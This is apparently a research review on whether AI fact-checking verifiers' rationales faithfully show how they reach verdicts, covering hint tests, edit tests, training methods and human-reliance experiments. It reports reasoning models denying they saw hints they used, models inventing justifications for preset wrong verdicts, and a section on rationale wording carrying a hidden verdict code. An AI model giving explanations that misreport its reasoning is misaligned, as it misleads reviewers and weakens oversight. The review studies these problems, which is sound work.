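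**Edit the decisive sentence.** This time the tester changes "eight weeks" to "twelve weeks" in the document, so the claim becomes unsupported. The verifier writes a new rationale and verdict, which gives four possible results:

| | Verdict stays Yes | Verdict changes to No |
|---|---|---|
| Rationale says eight weeks | The verifier missed the edit | The verdict responded to a fact that the rationale misreports |
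| Rationale says twelve weeks | The verdict ignores the evidence in the text, or the date calculation is wrong | What a faithful explanation would produce |

The bottom-right result shows that the verdict depends on the right fact, but not that the verifier used that fact the way its explanation describes. The test also needs a second edit that should not change the verdict, such as moving the reading group from the town hall to a school. Without this control, a verifier that changes its verdict after any edit would wrongly appear to depend on the right fact.

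These tests can reveal an unfaithful explanation, but passing all four doesn't prove that an explanation is faithful. For this reason, *RFEval* (2026), a benchmark of reasoning models, calls its measure a behavioural proxy. The measure requires the reasoning to take a consistent position and causally influence the answer.

### What general-purpose models do

Turpin, Michael and colleagues used the hint test in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023). According to *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026), text suggesting a particular answer significantly shifted the models' answers, but their reasoning didn't mention that text.

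Chen and colleagues extended the test to reasoning models in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). According to *Faithful or Fabricated?* (2026), they found low "reveal rates", meaning that the models seldom mentioned a hint even when it had clearly influenced the answer. *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* also describes reasoning models that denied seeing any hints while using them.

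Researchers disagree about how damaging this omission is. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues, against papers such as *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026), that reasoning can be faithful without naming the hint. Any short explanation leaves things out, and if the editor's opinion only tipped a close decision, a rationale that gives the main evidence is incomplete but not invented. But someone monitoring a verifier for bias would still need to know about the editor's opinion.

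In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) cut rationales short and inserted errors into them. They gave a 175-billion-parameter model eight sets of multiple-choice questions and collected 100 rationales per question, usually three to six sentences long. The table shows five of the sets. Its middle two columns give the average share of answers that changed, from 0 to 1, across all the points where the researchers cut the text or inserted an error.

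| Questions | Changed after cutting | Changed after a mistake | Accuracy without and with a rationale |
|---|---|---|---|
| AQuA (algebra) | 0.44 | 0.52 | 28%, 43% |
| LogiQA (logic) | 0.26 | 0.31 | 42%, 43% |
| HellaSwag (text completion) | 0.12 | 0.23 | 71%, 66% |
| OpenBookQA (school science) | 0.07 | 0.15 | 82%, 84% |
| ARC Easy (school science) | 0.02 | 0.07 | 96%, 96% |

The model's answers depended heavily on its rationales in algebra but hardly at all in easy science. On LogiQA, the most interesting case for verifiers, rationales improved accuracy by only one point, yet the answer often changed when the researchers altered them. Equal scores with and without a rationale therefore don't show that the model doesn't use it.

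Lanham and colleagues also compared models of different sizes. On seven of the eight sets, a 13-billion-parameter model changed its answer after reasoning more often than the 175-billion-parameter one. They suggest that a model relies on its rationale when it can't confidently answer without it. The smallest models were an exception and gained little from reasoning. If the same holds for verifiers, a small one might rely on its rationale to judge the claim about May but not to judge one that repeats a sentence from the document.

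A model's reasoning can also be unfaithful when nobody plants a hint. Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, asked models pairs of opposite questions, such as whether one place is south of another and then the reverse. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash reasoned correctly about hemispheres to answer No to one question. When asked the reverse, it often argued that "south of" means little for places on different continents, and answered No again.

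They tested 4,834 such pairs, with ten responses to each question. A pair counted as unfaithful if accuracy on the two questions differed by at least 50 percentage points and the errors matched the model's general tendency to answer Yes or No to that type of question. The rate of unfaithful pairs was 0.04% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended thinking and 0.37% for DeepSeek's R1. It was highest, at 13.5%, for GPT-4o-mini, the teacher model that wrote ThinknCheck's rationales.

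That rate may not apply to ThinknCheck's training data. Arcuschin and colleagues tested models that answered from memory, and they acknowledge that a change of wording may simply have made the models recall different facts. A document in the prompt should reduce that problem.

The same method would be easy to use on verifiers. One could have a verifier check "The roof work should be finished before May" against a document, and then check "The roof work should finish in May or later" against the same document. The document can support at most one of these claims. If the verifier passes both and gives a convincing rationale each time, at least one of the rationales is made up.

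### Explanations of yes-or-no decisions about two texts

Teofili and colleagues studied entity resolution, a task that resembles claim verification. A model reads two records, such as two camera listings, and decides whether they describe the same thing. The researchers used ten datasets to test Claude Sonnet 4.6, ChatGPT-5 and Llama 3.1 8B, the model ClearCheck was made from.

Each model produced a decision and two explanations. One explanation scored the importance of each part of the records, and the other proposed a change that would reverse the decision. Both are easy to test. Removing the parts scored as important shows how far accuracy falls, and making the proposed change shows whether the decision flips.

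The explanations varied with the wording of the prompt. For Claude and Llama, the correlation between the importance rankings from two prompts was often between 0 and 0.5, where 1 means the same order. ChatGPT-5 averaged about 0.6. The researchers set the temperature to zero, so random sampling doesn't explain the disagreement.

The two kinds of explanation were also inconsistent. If the model number determines whether two listings match, it should have a high importance score, and changing it should reverse the decision. But the fields that Llama proposed to change had received only 6% to 34% of its total importance score, depending on the prompt, compared with 72% to 78% for ChatGPT-5.

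Methods that ignore the model's own account and instead test the model on many altered records gave more trustworthy explanations, but each altered record requires another call to the model. For a small verifier, those extra calls would take little compute. One could delete each sentence of a document in turn and record how the verdict's probability changes. The result would be less readable than a rationale, but it would measure the verifier's behaviour directly.

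The study is limited evidence about trained verifiers because its models weren't fine-tuned to explain their decisions and most of the explanations were scores and edits, not prose.

### When a right verdict has no reason behind it

In *SMART* (2026), Vallurupalli and Ferraro examined whether rationales adequately support correct verdicts. Models judged scientific claims from their own knowledge, without a document. The researchers noticed that models often rejected a claim merely because they knew of no evidence for it.

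GPT-5.6 Sol read the rationales for claims whose correct label was "refute". If a rationale gave no specific reason against the claim, the verdict was changed to "unknown" and counted as incorrect. The table gives balanced accuracy (%) before and after this filter for models that reasoned step by step. SFBench contains claims about materials science.

| Model | SFBench, before | SFBench, after | SciFact, before | SciFact, after |
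|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 53.4 | 16.5 | 59.0 | 37.7 |
| Qwen3-8B | 61.0 | 36.9 | 70.7 | 54.8 |
| Qwen3-32B | 64.2 | 36.2 | 65.2 | 61.6 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 64.3 | 51.4 | 69.9 | 63.0 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 71.3 | 60.0 | 82.6 | 75.0 |

Smaller models generally lost the most, although Qwen3-32B lost more than Qwen3-8B on SFBench. Scores can fall below 50% because the filter only removes correct verdicts. With SMART, the researchers' own method, models first write and check relevant facts about the claim, which reduced Qwen3-8B's loss on SFBench from 24 points to 13.

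The filter measures whether the rationale justifies the verdict, not whether it is faithful. It would remove "I know of no evidence for this", even though that may be exactly why a small model rejected the claim. The filter would also be wrong for a document-based verifier. The library document doesn't mention the cost of the repairs, which is reason enough to flag the claim that they will cost £200,000.

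Still, the results show that a small model can get many verdicts right by rejecting anything unfamiliar. Those verdicts count fully towards its accuracy score.

### The nearest tests to a trained verifier

In *Better Answers, Weaker Evidence Control*, Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) edited the decisive sentence in scientific papers and compared student models trained from Qwen3-4B with and without a teacher's reasoning. The students answered questions about a paper rather than verifying claims.

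For each question, the researchers changed one fact in the paper so that it supported a different answer. They counted how often a student that had answered correctly from the original paper gave the same answer for the edited one. The last column, calculated for this report, gives these cases as a share of all questions. All figures are percentages.

| Training | Right on original | Right on edited | Kept the old answer, if right at first | Kept the old answer, of all questions |
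|---|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 49.0 | 44.5 | 20.1 | 9.8 |
| Answers only | 50.2 | 43.8 | 23.7 | 11.9 |
| Teacher's reasoning | 51.4 | 42.3 | 29.6 | 15.2 |
| On-policy distillation | 52.4 | 39.2 | 35.8 | 18.8 |

In on-policy distillation, the student writes its own attempts and the teacher supplies the training signal at each token. Accuracy rises from row to row on the original papers and falls on the edited ones. The student trained on the teacher's reasoning ignored the edit more often than the one trained on answers alone.

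The difference between those two students is modest, and Xu and colleagues report a confidence interval only for on-policy distillation. The student trained on reasoning presumably also wrote it out during the test, so this comparison again does not separate the effect of training on reasoning from the effect of writing it out. But it does not support the idea that learning from rationales makes a model more sensitive to its evidence.

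On-policy distillation did the most harm where the student already favoured the original answer without seeing the paper. It raised the rate at which the student kept that answer by about 5 points where the preference was weakest and 20 points where it was strongest. A verifier with the same weakness would tend not to flag claims that are true in general but absent from the document.

*JPO* reports evidence for the opposite view. Legal experts changed one decisive fact in each of 500 criminal cases, such as the severity of an injury or the quantity of a drug, and checked whether the model's prediction changed as the law requires. *JPO* concludes that its method made the model's reasoning substantially more responsive to such facts. But a model that had only learned more law would also do better on this test, so the result is weak evidence that the rationales show how the model reached its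 prediction.

The other two experiments changed the text of the rationale. In *Seeing the Edit*, Nguyen, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a three-billion-parameter model to detect edited photographs and explain what looked wrong. When they swapped in a different rationale, the verdict matched the new rationale rather than the image. The text clearly influenced the verdict, but it didn't help. The model that wrote its reasoning first performed near chance, while a version that gave only a verdict and the edited regions ranked an edited photo above an authentic one 93% of the time.

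Devasier (2026), in *Reasoning or Rationalization?*, came closest to running the missing test. Devasier had LLaDA-8B judge real-world claims from supplied evidence. LLaDA-8B is a diffusion model, which fills in the words of its answer in any order instead of from left to right. Devasier could fix the verdict and let the model write a justification around it, or fix the justification and let the model fill in the verdict.

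When Devasier set a wrong verdict in advance, the model justified it in 56% of cases, usually with faulty logic and sometimes with invented facts. In the other 44%, its justification contradicted the verdict. Devasier then hid words such as "true" and "supported" in these justifications and had the model fill in the verdict. Its accuracy was 57.3%, compared with 97.1% for justifications written by people.

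If all the justifications went into that second test, a model that followed them completely would have scored about 44%, and one that ignored them would have scored about 86%, its normal accuracy. So the justifications strongly influenced the verdict but didn't fully control it. The size of the effect could be quite different for ordinary verifiers, because they write from left to right, unlike LLaDA, and because LLaDA was only prompted to give justifications, not trained on a teacher's.

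### How can a rationale be unnecessary and still matter?

The evidence on trained verifiers seems contradictory. ClearCheck scores the same with and without a written rationale, which suggests that it often doesn't need one. But in the safety classifier that Chegini and colleagues tested, confidence in the verdict rose steadily as the rationale grew, which suggests that the text influences the verdict.

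A verifier can reach the same verdict in two ways. In direct mode, it can use only the document and the claim. In reasoning mode, it can also use the finished rationale, which nearly states the verdict. If the verifier's initial assessment of the document also influences the rationale, the two modes will usually agree. In that case, removing the rationale changes little, but replacing it with one that supports the opposite verdict may reverse the verifier's decision.

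Devasier found that LLaDA normally settled on a verdict in the first few steps, before it had written most of the justification. When Devasier made it write most of the justification first, accuracy fell from 86.2% to 71.9%, because errors in the justification changed correct verdicts to wrong ones.

In such a model, the rationale helps cause the verdict but doesn't fully explain it. Suppose word overlap biases a verifier toward treating the six-month claim as supported. It might write, "The document says how long the council expects the work to take, which matches the claim," and then answer Yes. That sentence contributes to the Yes, but it doesn't mention the word overlap that led the model to write it.

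Equal scores are also weaker evidence than they seem, because two modes can score the same and still disagree on many individual claims if the gains and losses cancel out. Seo and colleagues don't report how often ClearCheck's two modes gave the same verdict.

Even if a verifier gave the same verdict with and without a rationale on every claim, that wouldn't establish that the rationale shows how it reached the verdict. *Unveiling Confirmation Bias in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2025) found that answers with and without reasoning agreed mostly when the model already had a strong belief, and that unfaithful reasoning was more common when its belief was weak. If verifiers behave similarly, their rationales will be least trustworthy for borderline claims, where a reviewer most wants an explanation.

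### What developers have checked instead

Developers' published checks measure the quality of the explanation text. Rao and colleagues describe ThinknCheck as interpretable, but the 100 rationales they checked came from the teacher, not from ThinknCheck. GPT-4o did rate justifications written by the trained verifier HalluGuard, but only for plausibility. A verifier would get the same ratings for the same text whether or not it used that text to reach its verdict.

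Some papers also use "faithfulness" to mean something else. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations Between Question and Answer via Chain-of-Thought Correctness Perception Distillation* (2025) uses it for whether a student model's rationale supports its answer, as judged by a language model. This check is useful for finding contradictions, but a justification invented after the decision would easily pass it.

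Seo and colleagues could run a much better test on ClearCheck. They would take a few hundred supported claims, edit the decisive sentence in one copy of each document, and make a harmless edit to another copy as a control. They would run both modes and record the verdict, its probability and whether the rationale includes the new fact. Testing the version trained only on direct answers with the same documents would show whether rationale supervision made the verdicts more or less dependent on the evidence. Swapping the rationales of supported and unsupported claims would show how far a rationale can override the document.

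A rationale can still help someone who reviews flagged claims. If the rationale is that the document's figure is eight weeks, not six months, the reviewer can check the document and reject the claim, whatever made the verifier flag it. Misses are more of a problem, because a reviewer who reads only the flagged claims will never see the rationale for an unsupported claim that the verifier accepted.

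## Can training tie the verdict to the explanation?

Training can make a verifier's verdict depend more on the text of its explanation, but no published method ensures that the explanation shows how the model reached the verdict. FaithLens, an accurate recent verifier, rewards explanations that are useful to a reader, whether or not they are faithful. Other methods train the model's internal state, hide the document from the part of the model that gives the verdict, or train on deliberately wrong rationales. With any of these methods, the explanation can still leave out what decided the verdict.

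### FaithLens

FaithLens writes step-by-step reasoning, then a short explanation for the user, and then its verdict. To train it, Si, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *FaithLens*, started with Llama 3.1 8B and the open training examples behind FactCG. A large reasoning model, DeepSeek-V3.2, wrote the reasoning, explanation and verdict for 35,554 of these examples. The researchers then filtered them in three steps:

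1. They dropped 14,258 examples in which DeepSeek's verdict differed from the label.
2. They measured how confidently Llama predicted the correct label from the document, claim and reasoning, with and without the explanation. They dropped 4,363 examples in which the explanation didn't raise its confidence.
3. They put each remaining example into Llama's prompt as a demonstration. They kept it only if it made Llama more confident of the correct label on at least half of ten varied test cases, which removed another 5,004.

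The first step removed 40% of the examples, about twice the share that the same filter removed for ThinknCheck. This happened even though DeepSeek-V3.2 is a much stronger teacher than GPT-4o-mini. Many of the examples removed in the first step were probably mislabelled or unusually hard.

After fine-tuning on the 11,929 examples that were left, the researchers used reinforcement learning (GRPO) on another 16,714. The reward has three parts, each worth 0 or 1:

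reward = R(verdict) + R(explanation) + R(format)

R(verdict) is 1 if the verdict matches the label. R(explanation) is 1 if a second model, given the document, the claim and the explanation, predicts the correct label. This second model is Llama 3.1 8B without fine-tuning, which often needs the explanation to get the label right.

The explanation reward depends on the correct label, not on how FaithLens reached its own verdict. The table shows what it would probably pay for the claim that the library repairs will take six months, which is unsupported:

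| Verdict | What decided it | Explanation | R(verdict) | R(explanation) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsupported | The eight weeks in the document | The document says eight weeks | 1 | 1 |
| Unsupported | A habit of flagging any duration in months | The document says eight weeks | 1 | 1 |
| Supported | Word overlap | The claim matches the document's wording | 0 | 0 |
| Supported | Word overlap | The document says eight weeks | 0 | 1 |

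The first two rows get the same reward, although only the first explanation is faithful. In the last two rows the verdict is wrong, and the explanation that contradicts the verdict gets a higher reward than the one that gives the real reason for it. The reward therefore encourages usefulness, and it can even discourage faithfulness when the verifier is wrong.

### How much did the explanation reward add?

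Si and colleagues tested FaithLens on the eleven LLM-AggreFact datasets and Hover, using the versions that Seo and colleagues had cleaned. They also had GPT-4.1 rate the explanations for readability, helpfulness and informativeness.

| Version | Average macro F1 | Explanation rating |
|---|---|---|
| FaithLens | 86.4 | 90.4 |
| Without the explanation reward | 85.7 | 84.7 |
| Without the explanation filter | 85.8 | 83.4 |
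| Without fine-tuning before reinforcement learning | 83.4 | 88.1 |
| Without reinforcement learning | 82.6 | 83.8 |
| Without any filtering | 81.2 | 82.3 |
| Fine-tuned on labels only | 79.1 | – |

The explanation reward raised the rating by 5.7 points and accuracy by only 0.7. With about 1,200 test claims, the accuracy gain could easily be due to chance.

The last two rows are a fairly close comparison of training with and without explanations, because both versions used all 52,268 examples. The gap is 2.1 points, similar to ClearCheck's 2.9, but it also includes the effect of reinforcement learning. The unfiltered version may also have been at a disadvantage, because if the researchers paired DeepSeek's reasoning with the original labels, 40% of its fine-tuning examples contained reasoning for one verdict followed by the other.

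FaithLens scored higher than its teacher (84.4), MiniCheck-7B (80.7) and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 (86.1), though the lead over GPT-5.2 is too small to mean much. The large models also had no worked examples in their prompts, and adding some raised o1 from 76.8 to 85.1. The size of FaithLens's lead over ClearCheck is uncertain because the FaithLens paper's figure for ClearCheck, 80.1, is well below Seo and colleagues' own results.

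Another experiment suggests that the reasoning the verifier writes before its explanation matters more for accuracy than the explanation itself. After fine-tuning alone, a version trained on both scored 82.6. Training on the reasoning without the explanations gave 81.2, and training on the explanations without the reasoning gave 75.8. The explanation is the text meant for the user, and GPT-4.1 rated the reasoning much lower as an explanation, at 75.5. Si and colleagues didn't test the faithfulness of either text.

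The choice of the second model also matters. When DeepSeek-V3.2 replaced Llama, the explanation rating fell from 90.4 to 86.5. Si and colleagues suggest that a strong model can find the right label without relying on the explanation, so a bad explanation still gets the reward. A weak model probably relies on the explanation too much, and may accept one that merely asserts "the document does not support this claim".

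Three students compared FaithLens's explanations with GPT-4o's on 120 claims. They found FaithLens's more informative in 47% of cases and GPT-4o's in 12%, but preferred GPT-4o's slightly more often for readability. GPT-4.1 had rated only explanations of correct verdicts, so its ratings don't measure whether a reader could spot a wrong verdict.

### Training the internal state

Ananthula and Kumarappan, whose model explained computer code by describing unrelated algorithms, applied the training signal inside the model instead. They used tasks in which a program can compute the right label, such as whether a mathematical proof is valid. During training, they averaged the model's internal state over the tokens of the rationale, and a simple classifier had to predict the program's label from that average. They added the classifier's loss to the usual ones:

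L = L(text) + λ₁ × L(claim) + λ₂ × L(consistency)

Here L(text) is the ordinary loss on the words, L(claim) is the loss on the model's final claim, and L(consistency) is the classifier's loss. Reducing L(consistency) changes the model as well as the classifier, so that the classifier can recover the label from the model's internal state for the rationale.

The extra loss raised the classifier's accuracy from 51% to 100% on proofs in Lean, a language for machine-checked mathematics. On commentary about the board game Go, where the classifier had to place the chance of winning in one of ten bands, accuracy rose from 25% to 81%. In an artificial task, the researchers also replaced the rationale's internal state with the state from another example. The model's claim then followed the new state in 73% to 89% of cases, compared with 31% without the extra loss, so the information in the rationale's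 state could influence the claim.

The model's written explanations did not improve. Given a sorting program, it correctly labelled the running time but wrote that the program adds up a list. Its explanations stated the right running time in about 18% of cases, less than the 33% expected from guessing. A model with general language training did no better than one trained from scratch, and raising λ₂, the weight on the consistency loss, from 1 to 10,000 made no difference. Ananthula and Kumarappan explain that this loss depends only on the model's internal state, so no weight can make it reward better wording in the explanation.

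They acknowledge an important caveat. The explanations in the code experiment's training data were deliberately mismatched with the programs, so L(text) trained the model to write about the wrong algorithm. The experiment shows that a loss on the internal state can't repair bad training text, but not that a verifier trained on good rationales would write irrelevant ones.

They also tested on FEVER, a fact-checking dataset of claims and evidence, which is much closer to claim verification. When the classifier could use only the internal state of the evidence, it chose the correct label out of three 44% of the time, compared with about 84% when it could also use the claim. They take this as a sign that models rely on the claim's wording. But they describe the input as evidence followed by the claim. If a model processes text from left to right, its internal state for the evidence can't reflect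 a claim that comes later, so a low score would be expected from any such model. A rationale written after both texts would not have this limitation.

Ananthula and Kumarappan propose reinforcement learning on the generated text as the next step, with a program scoring what the model writes. No program can fully check a rationale about an ordinary document, but one could check that the rationale's quotations are exact.

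### Hiding the document from the verdict

A more direct way to make the verdict depend on the rationale is to predict the verdict from the rationale alone. Camburu and colleagues did this in 2018 with a separate network that chose the label, and accuracy fell by about 2.4 points.

Ananthula and Kumarappan tried to tie the final claim to the explanation within a single model. They blocked the direct connections from the input to the claim, so that the claim could depend only on the explanation. They say this makes it structurally impossible for the claim to bypass the explanation. But the model's internal state at each word of the explanation already contains information from the input, and that information can affect the claim even if the words don't express it.

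Their own results suggest that this happens. With the connections blocked, a classifier still recovered all the correct labels from the explanation's internal state, even though the explanations were about the wrong programs. When the classifier could use only the model's probabilities for the words, its accuracy fell to about 70%, and swapping explanations no longer moved its predictions in the expected direction. Most of the information had passed through the internal state, which readers can't see. Ruling this out would require a separate model that receives only the finished text.

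### SCOTT and counterfactual training

SCOTT leaves the document visible but trains the model to follow its rationale. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *SCOTT*, wanted to stop a small student model from guessing the answer directly from the question and treating the rationale as a separate task. A 20-billion-parameter teacher wrote one rationale for the right answer and another for a wrong one. The three-billion-parameter student learned to write the first rationale and its answer. The researchers also fed it the second rationale and trained it to give the matching wrong answer:

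L = −log p(r, y | x) − log p(y′ | x, r′)

Here r and y are the right rationale and answer, and r′ and y′ are the wrong ones. For the library claim, r′ might be "The council expects the work to take six months", and y′ would be "supported". The same input now has two possible answers, so the student has to use the rationale to choose between them.

They also changed how the teacher chose its words, because rationales are often too vague to justify an answer. Each candidate word t got this score:

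score = log p(t | right answer) + log [p(t | right answer) ÷ p(t | wrong answer)]

Suppose one word has a probability of 0.4 whichever answer the teacher is explaining, while another has a probability of 0.2 for the right answer and 0.05 for the wrong one. The first scores −0.9 and the second −0.2, so the teacher picks the second, which is more specific to the right answer. In a human check of 100 rationales, choosing words this way raised the share that justified the answer from 48% to 63%.

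Students given counterfactual training were about as accurate as those trained on ordinary rationales on four question sets, including one of true-or-false factual claims without documents, but they depended more on their rationales. Replacing half the words in a rationale lowered accuracy by as little as 1.1 points for a student trained on human-written rationales, and counterfactual training made the drop larger. Larger students were more accurate but relied less on their rationales.

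This dependence is a drawback for a verifier. Counterfactual training teaches the model to follow a rationale that contradicts the document, so if it later misreads "eight weeks" as "six months" in its own rationale, it will be less likely to notice and correct the mistake. The training inputs also carried a keyword that marked them as factual or counterfactual, so the model could learn to follow the rationale closely only when it sees the counterfactual keyword. But the larger losses from scrambled words suggest that the effect wasn't confined to inputs with that keyword.

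Wang and colleagues also measured simulatability, which is how much a rationale helps another model predict the student's answer. *Justified or Just Convincing?* (Zhu, Truong and colleagues, 2026) reports that Hase and Potts (2026) more recently made simulatability part of training. But a rationale can score high simply by stating the answer, so a high score doesn't prove that the rationale is faithful.

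### How the wording can carry the verdict

Even a model that sees only the finished rationale can receive a verdict that the rationale doesn't justify. Suppose developers train two models together, one to write rationales and one to turn them into verdicts, and reward them only for accuracy. The writer might produce these two rationales:

> The document says how long the council expects the work to take.

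> According to the document, the council has an expected length for the work.

To a person, the two openings mean the same thing, and neither mentions the eight weeks. But if the writer uses the first for claims it classifies as supported and the second for claims it classifies as unsupported, the other model can learn to predict the verdict from the opening alone. The verdict would then depend entirely on the rationale, even if the writer had classified the claims by word overlap.

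FaithLens uses a fixed second model, which makes such a private code harder to develop because the second model isn't trained alongside the writer. The writer can still state the verdict openly.

Allowing only exact quotations would leave less room for codes. The second model would receive the claim and some sentences copied from the document, and a simple program could confirm that the document contains those sentences. The writer could still signal through its choice of sentences, for example by quoting the line about the reading group whenever a claim is to be rejected. But a person would notice an irrelevant quotation much more easily than a code in the phrasing.

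Quotations don't help with claims that the document doesn't mention. No sentence in the library document shows that the £200,000 is absent, so the verifier can't return a quotation. The reader has to search the document or trust the verdict.

### Do explanations help people catch wrong verdicts?

A reader can check an explanation against the document even without knowing whether it reflects how the model reached its verdict. But in experiments, people often accept explanations without checking them, and explanations can make wrong answers more convincing.

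In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) gave 308 people difficult factual questions along with a language model's answers, half of which were wrong. Some answers came with an explanation, links to sources, or both. The last column gives the balanced accuracy that the participants' choices imply if they are treated as verifiers of the model's answers. All figures are percentages.

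| Shown with the answer | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2 | 78.2 | 44.5 |
| Explanation | 78.2 | 82.8 | 47.7 |
| Sources | 73.4 | 68.2 | 52.6 |
| Both | 79.9 | 76.9 | 51.5 |

Explanations made people accept more answers, both right and wrong. Only sources reduced the acceptance of wrong answers, and adding an explanation to the sources undid most of that benefit. The scores are low partly because the researchers chose questions that most people get wrong.

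Participants opened a source only about a quarter of the time, but they sometimes noticed when an explanation contradicted itself. One wrong answer included the claim that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, followed by populations of 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent. Participants relied less on wrong answers with such contradictions than on wrong answers with consistent explanations or no explanation.

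*Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026) reports the experiment closest to reviewing a verifier's output. Its 208 participants saw a claim, an AI system's verdict and two evidence documents they could click to open. They could use the verdict or ask for more research. They used wrong verdicts 39.5% of the time when the system explained its verdict, 32.1% when it explained its uncertainty, and 35.5% when it gave no explanation. These differences were not statistically significant.

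Explanations did make people less likely to open all the evidence. Without an explanation, 83% of participants opened every document, compared with 55% to 57% of those who saw one. Skipping a document saves effort when the explanation is accurate, but the reader can't discover what the explanation leaves out. Even so, people opened the evidence far more often than in Kim and colleagues' experiment, probably because it was on the same page instead of behind a link.

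An older experiment, reported in *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (2023), found more serious harm. People checked factual claims using explanations from ChatGPT. When the explanation was wrong, they judged 35% of claims correctly, compared with 49% with no help and 54% with passages retrieved from a reference source.

Zhu and colleagues asked 19 students to judge answers to mathematics problems. The students were right 83.6% of the time when they saw the answer alone and 80.9% when they also saw a justification. The sample is too small for that difference to mean much. In larger tests with language models as the judges, rewording the justifications or adding statements of confidence didn't make errors easier to catch. New information, such as the result of an outside fact-check, did help.

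The presentation of reasoning also affects how well people check it, and they don't always prefer the format that helps them most. *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?* (Lim, Shin and Hong, 2026) compared six formats with 50 participants. People preferred reasoning organised into plans or subproblems, but found planted errors more reliably in plain step-by-step text. They also reported more errors in correct reasoning when it was in the formats they preferred. *HoT* (2025) highlighted the supporting facts in each answer, which let 63 students check answers nearly 25% faster but also made them more likely to believe the answers were right.

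For a small verifier, these results favour a short explanation built around an exact quotation and shown next to the quotation's source passage. Developers could have a program reject any quotation that doesn't appear in the document. They could also show the claim and the quotation first, so that the reader compares "six months" with "eight weeks" before seeing the verdict, though none of these experiments tested that order.
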